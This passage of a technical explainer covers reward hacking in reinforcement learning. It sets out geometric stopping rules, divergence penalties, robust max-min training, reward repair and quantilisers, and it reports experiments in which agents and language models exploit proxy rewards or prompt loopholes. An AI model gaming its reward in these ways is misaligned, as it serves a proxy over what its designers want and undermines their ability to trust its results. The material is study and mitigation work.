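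The danger also grows as training continues. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of movement never increases along the path. If one stretch had a higher gain per unit than the stretch before it, a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would be steeper than the earlier stretch. Because Ω is convex, that line was available, so steepest ascent would have taken a direction at least as steep. The angle between the path and P therefore never shrinks, which is why Goodhart's law tends to appear late in training.

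### A stopping rule from the dual cone

A step d is safe if it lowers no reward within θ of P. Of these rewards, the one at the largest angle from d is tilted θ from P, directly away from d, so its angle with d is θ plus the angle between d and P. This sum must not exceed 90°, so the step is safe exactly when the angle between d and P is at most 90° − θ. The safe steps therefore form a round cone around P, which is the dual of the round cone of candidate rewards, and the half-widths of the two cones add up to 90°.

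The cosine of the angle between d and P is P·d divided by |P||d|, and the cosine of 90° − θ is sin θ. The condition becomes

P·d / |d| ≥ |P| sin θ

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of movement in visit counts, which the designer can compute without knowing R. Training stops before the first step that fails the test. In the square, the threshold is 3.61 × sin 52.1° ≈ 2.85. The first stretch passes with a rate of 3.61 and the second fails with a rate of 2, so training stops at the peak.

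The published pseudocode reverses this inequality, so its loop continues while the rate is at or below the threshold. In the square, the loop would stop before the first step. The paper's Corollary 1 gives the correct direction. The paper states the theorem behind this corollary for angles up to 180 degrees, but that range is too wide. The theorem holds for angles up to 90 degrees. At 180 degrees, every reward is a candidate, so no step is safe, yet any step that doesn't lower the proxy satisfies the formula.

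Training stops sooner when θ is larger. Suppose the proxy values n rooms equally, and m of them are unfinished, meaning the robot does not yet always clean them. The steepest direction raises the cleaning probability equally in those m rooms, which increases the proxy reward at a rate of √m. The threshold is √n sin θ, so training continues only while the unfinished share m/n is at least sin² θ (derived here). At 30 degrees, the robot stops once fewer than a quarter of the rooms are unfinished, compared with three quarters at 60 degrees.

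Karwowski and colleagues also state that, among all the policies on the path, the stopping point has the best worst-case value over the candidates. This is not always true (derived here). In the three-room cube with proxy (1, 1, 1), a bound of 36 degrees and a start at (0.8, 0.5, 0), the rule stops at (1, 1, 0.5). By then, the value under every candidate of the same length as the proxy has risen by at least 0.72. If the robot had continued to (1, 1, 1), the value under each of them would have risen by at least 0.79 since the start. The last stretch lowers the value under some candidates, but those had already gained more than the minimum.

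A designer who will deploy only the final policy can use the same inequality less cautiously, by applying the test to the whole move from the starting policy instead of to each step. The whole move passes in both the cube and the square. In the square, its rate is 3.54, and true value rises from 1 to 2. However, the robot may go past the peak, because testing the whole move protects only the starting value and not the gains made along the way, which testing each step would protect.

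### How the rule performed

Karwowski and colleagues tested both the geometric account and the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, grids with a cliff that the agent sometimes slips off, environments with random transitions and up to 512 states, and trees. For each environment, they drew two random rewards, treated one as true, and built ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. They simulated stronger optimisation by reducing the learner's randomness step by step.

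Of the 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed true reward rising and then falling. The drops tended to be larger when the angle between proxy and true reward was larger, as expected from the geometry, although the correlation was modest (0.29). The number of states made no significant difference. The 19.3% figure depends on how the experimenters sampled the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often proxies written by people fail.

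With the stopping rule, no run showed a drop, but the rule gave up a lot of true reward. The average loss was about 10% in the random environments, 20% in the trees, 30% to 40% in the grids and 44% in the cliff runs. Losses varied widely between runs. The median loss in the random environments was close to zero, while a quarter of the cliff runs lost more than 70%. In some runs the loss was negative, because stopping early avoided a larger fall.

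These losses occurred even though the experimenters knew both rewards and could calculate the angle between them. A designer with only a rough upper bound on that angle would have to stop training even earlier. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method only where avoiding a drop in true reward matters more than performance.

They also suggest recovering some of the loss by refining the proxy. When the rule is about to stop training, the designer obtains a more accurate proxy, with a smaller θ, and training continues. If the refinements become accurate enough, they argue, training ends at a policy that is optimal for R. The learner has to recompute its direction after each refinement, a step the printed pseudocode omits. Without it, the procedure could keep refining the proxy forever without a harmful direction ever becoming safe.

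### Where a bound on the angle could come from

If the bound is too large, the rule only stops training too early. If it is too small, Karwowski and colleagues warn, the result can be as bad as unrestricted training. In the square, the correct angle is 52.1 degrees. Underestimating it as 40 degrees does no harm here, because the threshold is then 2.32 and the second stretch still falls below it. At 30 degrees, the threshold drops to 1.80 and the robot continues to (1, 1).

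Karwowski and colleagues propose two sources for θ. A designer who learned the proxy from data might derive a bound on the angle from the learning method and the amount of data. A designer with a slow but reliable way to evaluate true reward, such as expert judgement, could estimate the angle directly. For the calculation, they refer to *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023). *STARC* defines a family of distances between rewards, which are computed by removing differences that don't affect rankings, rescaling both rewards and comparing the results. One way to remove those differences is to add potential shaping, with the value function of some fixed policy as the potential. The worst-case loss over choices of policies is guaranteed to be small when the distance is small and large when the distance is large.

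The angle in V belongs to this family, and any two members differ by at most constant factors. But the stopping rule uses the angle itself, so a designer who measures a more convenient distance has to allow for those factors.

Critics of the rule object that real proxies fail by breaking down in new situations, rather than by being slightly inaccurate everywhere. In a familiar anecdote, a colonial government in India paid a bounty for dead snakes. The bounty worked while people hunted wild snakes but stopped working once they began to breed snakes. On this view, a proxy that is accurate to within a small error everywhere is nearly harmless anyway, and the dangerous proxies are those that break down in situations nobody has yet seen.

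The anecdote fits the geometry and shows how misleading an estimate of θ can be. Let the two coordinates of the square be hunting and farming, let the true reward be (1, −2), and let the bounty be (1, 1). As long as nobody farms, the two rewards agree on every policy in the data, and an estimate from that data would be zero degrees. The actual angle is 108 degrees, which is too large for the rule to offer any protection. The bound therefore has to cover directions that nobody has tried. *STARC* likewise notes that accuracy on a test set holds only for the data in that set, and that optimisation moves the policy away from that data.

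The other half of the objection is also largely right. If θ is correct, a change d that does not lower the proxy can reduce true value by at most |R||d| sin θ (derived here). When θ is 5 degrees, this is less than 9% of |R||d|, so the rule can prevent little harm. The rule is most useful at moderate angles, where unrestricted training could do real damage and a designer might still be able to justify the bound. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies (2026)* replaces the angle with a correlation, which depends on a chosen distribution of behaviour.

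### Learners that adjust parameters

Most learners adjust the parameters of a program that computes action probabilities, rather than moving through Ω by steepest ascent. Their path through Ω depends on how the parameters affect those probabilities.

Suppose the two-room robot has one parameter z per room and cleans that room with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the two-action version of a softmax. If it follows the gradient of the proxy (3, 2) in very small steps, each probability changes more and more slowly as it approaches 1, so the robot never reaches a face. From the same starting policy, true value rises steadily from 1 towards 2. The proxy gain per unit of movement stays above 3.2, so the stopping rule is never triggered (derived here). The softmax robot avoids the drop in true value that occurs under steepest ascent, but it also never reaches that method's peak of 2.17.

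The inequality still holds for such learners because it compares two policies, regardless of how the learner got from one to the other. But the guarantee that the rate never increases may fail. Karwowski and colleagues note that training might then stop at a worse point than necessary, but it would still be safe.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed softmax learners in more detail. Each output influences the parameter update in proportion to its current probability. They prove that if the proxy is wrong only about outputs that the starting policy almost never produces, training on the proxy stays close to training on the true reward for a limited time, which is longer when those outputs are less likely at the start. The angle θ does not depend on these probabilities, so one large error on a very rare output could make θ large while hardly affecting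 a short training run. Their proofs assume a simple kind of softmax policy, exact gradients and a single prompt.

Adjusting parameters also brings a problem that does not exist in Ω, where value is linear. A direction that raises true value at first can lower it after a finite step. The blind agent in the two rooms, with true reward (0, 3, 1, 1), goes right with probability p and has true value

0.5 + 5.5p − 3p²

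At p = 0.9 the slope is 0.1, so raising p slightly increases true value. But raising p all the way to 1 lowers true value from 3.02 to 3.

A bound on curvature prevents this. Suppose the gradient g of a value function changes by at most L per unit of movement in the parameters. A step d then changes the value by at least

g·d − (L/2)|d|²

The first term grows in proportion to the size of the step and the second with its square, so the step helps if it is short enough. For the blind agent, L is 6, and any increase in p below 0.033 raises true value. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) shows that when a learner follows the exact gradient of one objective, a step of 1/L times the gradient gives the largest guaranteed improvement. In this example, that step leads to the exact maximum, p = 11/12.

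### Cone-constrained updates

With several objectives, the learner needs a direction that improves all of them and a step short enough for each. A standard method chooses the direction d that maximizes the smallest of the gains gᵢ·d, minus ½|d|². This d is the shortest weighted average of the gradients gᵢ. If it is zero, no direction improves every objective to first order. Jörg Fliege and Benar Svaiter introduced this method in 2000, and *Auto-conditioned Gradient Descent Methods for Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) reviews it. *First-order Methods for Unconstrained Vector Optimization Problems* (2024) covers the version for a general cone order, which takes the worst case over the dual cone instead of over a list of objectives.

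*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) applies a related idea to an agent that must perform a task within safety limits. It combines all present and future violations of those limits into a single risk score between 0 and 1. If violations are measured exactly, only a policy that never violates a limit scores zero. The learner then has two gradients: g₁, which raises task value fastest, and g₂, which reduces risk fastest.

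If the two gradients make an angle of more than 90 degrees, following either one damages the other objective. The method removes the conflicting part of each:

g₁⁺ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂, and g₂⁺ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₁|²) g₁

The first projected gradient is perpendicular to g₂, so it raises task value without affecting risk to first order. The second reduces risk without affecting task value. Any combination of the two with positive weights therefore improves both objectives. Within the plane of the two gradients, these combinations form the interior of the dual cone of g₁ and g₂ (derived here), so the method confines training to the safe directions for two measured objectives.

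For example, let g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1). Adding them gives (−1, 1), which reduces risk but lowers task value. The projected gradients are (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 1). Hao and colleagues weight these to have the same length and then add them, which gives about (0.14, 0.58). Moving in that direction raises task value at a rate of 0.14 and reduces risk at a rate of 0.31.

The equal lengths also make the step size simple to choose. If L₁ and L₂ bound the curvature of task value and risk, any step size below both 1/(2L₁) and 1/(2L₂) is guaranteed to raise task value and reduce risk. This limit is the same however strongly the gradients conflict, but the amount of progress shrinks with the square of the sine of the angle between them and vanishes when they are exactly opposed. When they are nearly opposed, the algorithm drops the task objective and follows g₂ alone.

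The guarantee requires exact gradients and known curvature bounds, and it applies only to updates where the gradients conflict. Under further assumptions, Hao and colleagues prove that the policy gets close to the lowest achievable risk after finitely many updates and stays there, although risk may rise slightly along the way.

In an emergency-braking task, the learned policy stopped safely from all 15 test positions, and its average cost was 1.05% above the optimum. Constrained policy optimisation, an older method, was also safe, but its average cost was 39% above the optimum. Three other methods each failed from at least one position. The next table compares the method with PCRPO on four simulated robot tasks. PCRPO is an earlier algorithm that also projects conflicting gradients but gives them fixed equal weights.

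| Task | Episodes with a violation, cone method | Return, cone method | Episodes with a violation, PCRPO | Return, PCRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 4.9% | 23.7 | 42.8% | 22.0 |
| CarGoal | 0.5% | 28.6 | 11.9% | 24.9 |
| DoggoGoal | 0.3% | 25.1 | 16.8% | 8.8 |
| RacecarGoal | 4.5% | 13.9 | 6.6% | 15.2 |

The cone method had the lowest violation rate of the constrained methods on three of the four tasks. Some violations remain, which the theorem doesn't rule out because it guarantees only a decrease in risk, not zero risk, and because the learner uses estimated gradients.

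Like the Pareto rule, the method protects only the objectives the designer measures. In the numerical example, an unmeasured objective with gradient (1, −1) would fall at a rate of 0.45 even though both measured objectives improve. To first order, the cone protects a third objective only if the part of its gradient in the plane of g₁ and g₂ is a non-negative combination of those two gradients (derived here).

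*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can do poorly on an objective even when the designer measures it, if its reward is simply added to another. The researchers trained a language model to solve mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. With the two rewards added together, the model found a correct answer within four attempts on 22% of problems. When short answers earned extra credit only if they were also correct, it did so on 58%. Several rules that constrained or rescaled the rewards also lost correctness, so accounting for the conflict does not by itself guarantee a good result.

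### Approximate versions for language models

Nobody can compute a large language model's visit counts exactly, or bound the angle between its proxy reward and what people want. So researchers have looked for signals available before or during training that serve a similar purpose.

*SimHack* (2026) predicts when a training run will begin to exploit its reward, without carrying out the run. Its median error was 11.3% of the actual onset time, lower than the error of an estimate from five real runs with the same settings. A designer could use such a forecast to decide when to stop training. Unlike the angle bound, the forecast is based on how similar runs behaved, so it gives no worst-case guarantee.

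Another approach is to trust the proxy less where a small error would matter most. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies this to individual answers. Training makes an answer more likely if its proxy score is above average and less likely if it is below. The method gives less weight to answers for which a small error in the reward model could reverse the direction of that change. In a small demonstration, ordinary training settled on two answers that exploited the reward model, while the weighted version reached the highest true reward of the three methods tested.

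Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the directions in which training can move a model's parameters. They first trained a model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its parameters moved. They then projected every later update onto those directions. They tested this on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt that let the model earn reward without solving them. This setup is close to what the critics of the angle bound have in mind, because the proxy is reasonable until the model discovers the loophole.

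Under ordinary training, true reward peaked at 0.51, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. With the projection, it was between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. Deng and colleagues also tried gradient regularisation, which *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes as a way to steer a model towards regions where the proxy stays accurate. This delayed the collapse, leaving true reward at 0.39 after one pass, but it had collapsed by the end of the second.

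The experiment used a single model with three billion parameters, and no theorem explains the result. The trusted directions also form a subspace, not a cone, so whenever the projection allows an update it allows the opposite update too. The projection can block unfamiliar kinds of change, but it cannot separate familiar changes that help from those that harm.

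## Weaker guarantees when the exact ones fail

A designer often has a single proxy, no list of candidate true rewards, and no trustworthy bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, so none of the exact guarantees applies. The designer may still be able to limit how much true value is lost through the proxy's errors, or rule out harm while the agent stays close to behaviour that people already trust. Each of these weaker guarantees depends on an assumption about how the proxy goes wrong, and checking that assumption is usually harder than proving the guarantee.

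### Tolerating small reversals

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* relaxes its own definition by ignoring reversals smaller than some ε, and the same relaxation works for rewards. Call P and R ε-hackable if two allowed policies have visit counts η and η′ for which

P·η′ − P·η > ε and R·η − R·η′ > ε

With ε = 0 this is ordinary hackability. Now suppose that P(s,a) and R(s,a) differ by at most δ for every state-action pair. Visit counts add up to 1/(1−γ), so the proxy value and true value of any policy differ by at most δ/(1−γ). Adding the two inequalities gives

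(P − R)·η′ + (R − P)·η > 2ε

The left side is at most 2δ/(1−γ), so ε must be less than δ/(1−γ). So the two rewards cannot rank a pair of policies in opposite orders with a gap of more than δ/(1−γ) on each reward (derived here, using a step from the paper's proof for transition models).

For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 100, so a reversal of 1 is only 1% of the range. But in many tasks, the total value available is much smaller. If a task gives a reward of 1 only once, its total value is at most 1, and the agent could lose all of it without exceeding the limit.

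In other cases the limit is far too pessimistic, because potential shaping can make two rewards look very different without changing any ranking. Using shaping to remove as much of the difference as possible before measuring δ gives a tighter limit. If R is known, a linear programme can find the exact largest ε for which some η and η′ in Ω satisfy P·(η′ − η) ≥ ε and R·(η − η′) ≥ ε. For the cleaning robot with true reward (1, 1, 1) and proxy (1, 1, 0), this maximum is 0.5, reached by moving from (0, 0, 1) to (0.5, 0, 0).

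The definition also misses cases where a tiny rise in the proxy comes with a large true loss, because it counts a reversal only when both differences exceed ε. Moving from (0, 0, 1) to (0.01, 0, 0) raises the proxy by 0.01 and lowers true value by 0.99. Designers usually care only about the true loss, and its limit is 2δ/(1−γ), which is twice as large.

### A slight error that reverses every ranking

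A small example (derived here) shows that these limits are not just artefacts of worst-case reasoning. A robot has one repair to do, worth 1. At each step, it can either collect spare parts or do the repair, after which nothing earns any reward. The designer sees collecting parts as progress and adds 0.02 to the proxy for each step the robot spends on it, even though collecting parts has no value in itself.

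With γ = 0.99, a robot that does the repair with probability p at each step has

true value = p / (0.01 + 0.99p), and proxy value = (0.02 + 0.98p) / (0.01 + 0.99p)

As p goes from 0 to 1, true value rises from 0 to 1 while proxy value falls from 2 to 1. The proxy ranks all policies in exactly the wrong order, even though no entry is off by more than 0.02. The best policy for the proxy collects parts forever. (Subtracting 0.01 from every proxy reward brings the largest error down to 0.01, so the example attains the limit of 1 exactly.)

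The error matters because the robot looks far ahead. Its effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of future steps that count. Collecting parts forever earns 0.02 times the horizon, compared with 1 for the repair, so the proxy ranks every policy correctly when the horizon is below 50 steps and backwards when it is above. More generally, keeping reversals below ε requires δ ≤ ε(1−γ), so an agent that looks ten times further ahead needs a proxy ten times more accurate.

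Errors in a world model are worse. For these, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* lets δ be the most by which the model and reality can disagree about the probability of any set of next states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, there are no reversals larger than ε as long as the effective horizon is at most

H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

which the paper calls the safe horizon. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, it is 11 steps. With the reward error of the same size, it was 100. At a horizon of 100 steps, a transition error of 0.01 allows reversals of almost 50. A wrong reward costs at most δ per step, but a wrong transition can leave the agent in a bad state for every step that follows, so for small errors the damage grows with the square of the horizon. The paper's rule of thumb is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ).

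A designer can apply these results by training with a smaller γ. This limits what the agent can gain from an error, but it also changes what "true value" means, because harm that arrives after the horizon barely counts under either reward. The guarantee is therefore only suitable for tasks whose consequences appear quickly.

### Correlation under a base policy

Requiring the proxy to be accurate everywhere is unrealistic. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that in real cases of reward hacking, the proxy and true rewards can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. They require only that the two rewards correlate under a base policy. Let w₀ be the base policy's visit counts, scaled by 1−γ so that they add up to 1, and let w be the same for a new policy. The proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward, over state-action pairs drawn from w₀, is r > 0.

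Let σ_P and σ_R be the standard deviations of the two rewards under w₀, and let G_P and G_R be the new policy's gains in average reward per step. The *chi-squared divergence* measures how far the new policy has moved:

χ² = Σ (w − w₀)² / w₀

Their theorem covers every policy that visits only pairs the base policy also visits:

G_R/σ_R ≥ (1/r) [G_P/σ_P − √((1−r²) χ²)]

If the bracket is positive, true value has risen. The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The remainder, defined as the proxy minus r times the true reward, then has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from w₀ to w can raise the average remainder by at most √(1−r²) times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

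The theorem has the same form as the angle-based stopping rule, but in a different geometry (derived here). The length of a policy change is √χ², so changes towards things the base policy rarely does are long. The length of a reward is its standard deviation, so r is the cosine of the angle θ between the proxy and true reward. The bound is positive exactly when the angle between the change and the proxy is less than 90° − θ.

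This geometry handles the snake bounty better. If nobody farms snakes under the base policy, data from that policy gives a correlation of 1 between bounties and true reward, but the theorem excludes farming. If the cleaning robot's base policy is (0.5, 0, 1), it never skips the kitchen, so the theorem doesn't cover the harmful move to (0.6, 0, 0). But the base policy also never cleans the bedroom, so the theorem can't certify a robot that starts cleaning it.

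For a proxy learned from data, the prediction error can give a lower bound on the correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction e of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − e. The penalty shrinks slowly as the error falls. An error of 1% of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.99, but at 0.99 the factor √(1−r²) is still 0.14.

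### What the correlation leaves out

Potential shaping changes the correlation without changing how policies are ranked (derived here). Suppose the cleaning robot visits the three rooms in turn and its base policy cleans each with probability ½. The proxy that ignores the kitchen has a correlation of 0.71 with the true reward. If the designer adds ½ to the proxy whenever the robot is in the kitchen, whatever it does there, the correlation rises to 0.82, the cosine of the 35-degree angle found earlier. For a change of policy to (1, 1, 0.5), this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.28 of a room to 0.63, compared with an actual gain of 1.

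The opposite problem, a high correlation with a proxy that is unsafe to raise, is more serious. Suppose the base policy in the robot example does the repair with probability ½ at each step. The correlation between proxy and true reward is then 0.9998, because the large reward on the step when the repair happens dominates both. Yet the proxy ranks every policy backwards. The theorem still holds, since its bound is never positive here, but the high correlation doesn't show whether raising the proxy is safe. The same problem could arise in the traffic task, where average speed and commute time may both depend heavily on the number of cars on the road, which the policy doesn't control.

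Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any r strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. In their constructions, only one of the agent's choices affects its reward, and both rewards favour the same action, so the two rewards are equivalent and shaping accounts for all their disagreement. If the designer first removes the shaping part of the proxy, as measured in the new geometry, and the true reward correlates positively with what remains, a small enough step along the proxy always gives a positive bound (derived here). Checking that this correlation is positive requires information about which policy changes raise true value, which a correlation between raw rewards doesn't provide.

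### How the penalty performed

The theorem suggests training the agent to maximise average proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_P√(1−r²). Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, ORPO (occupancy-regularised policy optimisation), trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two policies' state-action pairs apart, and estimates w/w₀ from its output.

Developers of language models usually penalise the KL divergence between action probabilities instead. This difference hardly matters for chat models, because they give a single answer to each prompt, so the frequencies of answers are the visit frequencies. But it matters for agents that act repeatedly. Suppose an agent leaves a good state with probability 1% per step and never returns. Raising that to 2% barely changes its action probabilities, but with γ = 0.99, the discounted share of time it spends in the good state falls from 50% to 34%.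 Laidlaw and colleagues use an environment of this kind to prove that no penalty from a broad class of action-based penalties can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

They tested the penalties in five environments. The table shows median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
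|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering (grid world) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Training on the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy everywhere, while adding a χ² penalty on visit counts beat it everywhere. The χ² penalty recovered most of the possible gain in the insulin task, but only about a sixth in the pandemic task, where the proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns. A KL penalty on visit counts did slightly better in the pandemic task, at −10.24, so what the penalty compares seems to matter more than which divergence it uses. In the language-model task, a large reward model stood in for the true reward.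 When another model judged the answers, the policies trained with the χ² penalty beat the starting model on 52% to 54% of prompts in every run, while one run with the KL penalty won on only 12%.

These results use the best value of λ, which the researchers chose by looking at true reward. In traffic, halving that value made some runs collapse, and quartering it lowered the median to −54. A designer who can't measure true reward might choose the largest value tested, λ = σ_P, which is safe in theory for any positive correlation. In the insulin task, that value gave −113 when the penalty covered state-action pairs, well below the base policy's −72.6. An exact optimiser could not have caused this loss, because it could always have kept the base policy and incurred no penalty. The loss must come from approximate training, which the theorem doesn't cover.

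### Training against the worst correlated reward

The bound in the theorem is not the best possible. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* computes the exact worst case. It considers every reward that has correlation r with the proxy and a given mean and standard deviation under the base policy. An imaginary adversary then picks the one that gives the current policy the lowest value. Apart from keeping the required correlation, the adversary puts low rewards on the pairs that the policy visits more often than the base policy does. If g = G_P/σ_P, the guaranteed gain, in units of σ_R, is

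r g − √(1−r²) √(χ² − g²)

Training maximises this quantity, so the method is called max-min. In the geometry above, the formula equals √χ² · cos(α + θ), where α is the angle between the change and the proxy (derived here). It is positive for exactly the same policies as the earlier bound, so both methods certify the same policies, but the new guarantee is larger. For the cleaning robot's move to (1, 1, 0.5), with the kitchen bonus included, the guarantee rises from 0.63 of a room to 1, which is the actual gain. A designer who knows only a lower limit on the correlation can use that limit as r, because a higher correlation only improves the worst case.

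A linear variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights, and the adversary chooses only the weights. This rules out far-fetched rewards, and the adversary's weights show the designer which features the policy neglects. The assumption fails in some of the cases that motivate the method. In the pandemic task, the proxy's features are infections, the severity of restrictions and how smoothly the restrictions change. The true reward adds political cost, so no weighting of the proxy's features reproduces it. In experiments, the linear variant performed worse when the evaluation used features missing from training, while the general version's performance hardly changed.

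Both versions had better worst-case returns than ORPO and similar true rewards. The better worst-case returns are partly expected, because max-min training maximises worst-case return. A fairer test used 1,000 sampled sets of feature weights at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic tasks. Over a wide range of levels, the general version had the highest average return and the lowest variance. Some of the improvement over the original ORPO comes from better estimates of visit frequencies, because ORPO also improved when its discriminator got more training. Accurate estimates need a lot of data, because the paper's error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

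How to choose r is still unsettled. The researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. Unlike ORPO's tuning, this search doesn't need the true reward. But it selects r by performance without measuring the real correlation, and the guarantee fails if that correlation is lower than r. The reported worst-case returns also leave out runs that entered states the base policy never visits. The adversary could make rewards in those states arbitrarily low, so those runs have no guarantee.

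### Repairing the proxy

The designer can correct the proxy where training exposes a mistake, instead of keeping the agent close to a base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds a learned correction to the proxy and updates that correction in rounds. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current repaired proxy, then asks people which run they prefer in pairs of runs from that policy and a reference policy.

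These preferences alone do not determine the correction, because one can explain a preference by either raising the better run's score or lowering the worse run's. The method favours lowering the worse run's score, and it discourages corrections to runs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. Both effects fade over the rounds. With the repair robot, people would prefer the run with a finished repair to the one with a growing pile of parts, so the correction would lower the bonus for collecting parts. Once that bonus falls below 0.01 per step, the corrected proxy ranks every policy correctly.

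The researchers tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks, with simulated preferences. After two rounds, it beat all the alternatives except in traffic, where it matched the best one. Its final policies were better than the reference policy in all four tasks, and it still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random. This is an advantage over the penalties, which depend on a base policy worth staying close to.

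The paper proves that if the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, its true value is at least that of the reference policy. The paper also claims unhackability, but only for these two policies, which adds nothing to the comparison. Because the trained policy is optimal for the repaired proxy, unhackability here only rules out the case where the reference policy has a higher true value but a strictly lower proxy value, and the first result already excludes that case.

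A badly flawed proxy can pass such a test. With (0.5, 0, 1) as the reference policy, the cleaning robot's proxy (1, 1, 0) passes without any repair, even though it gives the kitchen no weight and a robot trained on it can still do harm if training stops early. In the experiments, too, training new policies for longer on the repaired insulin reward eventually made performance worse, although this did not happen with the repaired traffic and pandemic rewards.

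The proof also assumes that people compare every pair of runs the two policies can produce, make no errors in these comparisons, and judge each run by how far its actions fall short of optimal ones. In the experiments, the simulated preferences were noisy and depended on total reward, so the theorem does not explain the good results. A second theorem bounds the total shortfall over many rounds for a version of the method that explores more widely, but the experiments did not use that version.

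### Limiting how far the agent can go

A shorter horizon limits how much an agent can gain from an error. A cap on unusual behaviour does so more directly. Suppose the proxy errs only by overpaying, so that P = R + C with C ≥ 0 everywhere. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* calls such proxies overly optimistic and argues that they account for most known examples of reward hacking. If the agent visits no state-action pair more than k times as often as a base policy with visit counts η₀, it collects at most k times the base policy's overpayment, so

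R·η − R·η₀ ≥ P·η − P·η₀ − (k−1) C·η₀

For the repair robot whose base policy does the repair with probability ½ at each step, the overpayment C·η₀ is about 0.02 (derived here). With k = 2, any change that doesn't lower the proxy can reduce true value by at most 0.02. Without a cap, training on the proxy would reduce true value by 0.99.

The assumption is less restrictive than it looks. Leaving out the reward for a clean kitchen is equivalent, up to potential shaping, to over-rewarding the robot for skipping the kitchen. Adding a constant to the proxy turns any bounded error into excess reward, but it also raises C·η₀ and can make the bound useless. The designer needs evidence that the base policy rarely does the things the proxy rewards too highly, and can look for it by inspecting that policy's behaviour.

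Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser*, proposed in 2016, enforces such a cap for a single decision. It ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by the proxy and draws at random from the top fraction q of that distribution, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. Over a sequence of decisions, these factors multiply. An agent that may double the probability of an action at each of ten steps can make some sequences about a thousand times more likely, so the designer has to apply the cap to visit counts or to whole sequences.

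Like the χ² penalty and the max-min method, a cap excludes anything the base policy never does. This is acceptable when the agent can improve by doing familiar things in better proportions, as in insulin dosing, but a cap is of little use to a designer who wants the agent to find a strategy nobody has tried.

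## Using the tests to design a reward

Each test assumes that the designer knows something different, so the designer has to match the test to the task. Take a team that trains a language model to answer medical questions. Its proxy is a rubric score and its true reward is good medical advice. The team could work in this order:

1. List the policies that the learner can reach. If the team will deploy one of a dozen saved versions of the model, only those twelve matter. If the model advises patients while it learns, every version along the way matters too.
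2. Write down what the team knows about R in a form that a test can use, such as candidate rewards, comparisons between behaviours, or answers that doctors have scored.
3. Choose what must not get worse, and compared with what.
4. Pick a test from the table below.
5. Decide before training which observation would show that the test's assumptions have failed.

Whether a training run looks harmful can depend on what it is compared with. In the experiment by Li and colleagues with rewards for correct and for short answers, a small model solved 14.0% of problems within four attempts before training and 13.8% after training on the sum of the two rewards. Compared with the starting model, training did almost no harm. But the same model reached 48.1% when trained on correctness alone, 34 percentage points higher than when trained on the sum.

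| What the designer has | Guarantee | Price | Sign of a failed assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finite list of policies and their true ranking | The proxy ranks no pair in the wrong order | Mixtures and intermediate policies are not covered | The deployed policy explores or keeps learning |
| A ban on every action the proxy misjudges | Raising the proxy is safe among the remaining policies | The ban must never fail | A banned action in the logs |
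| Proxies that combine, with non-negative weights, into R | No Pareto improvement lowers R | Unmeasured features have no protection | An outside evaluation falls while every proxy holds |
| Trusted comparisons between behaviours | Changes that pass the dominance test are safe | Safe improvements run out at a non-dominated policy | Comparisons that contradict one another |
| A bound on the angle between P and R | Training stops before a step that could lower R | Average losses of 10% to 44% in experiments | Behaviour that the data behind the bound never included |
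| A base policy under which P and R correlate | A lower limit on the gain in R | No behaviour that is new to the base policy | Visits to states the base policy avoids |
| A trusted policy that rarely collects overpaid rewards | A cap on departures limits the loss | Little room for new strategies | Overpaid behaviour in the trusted policy |

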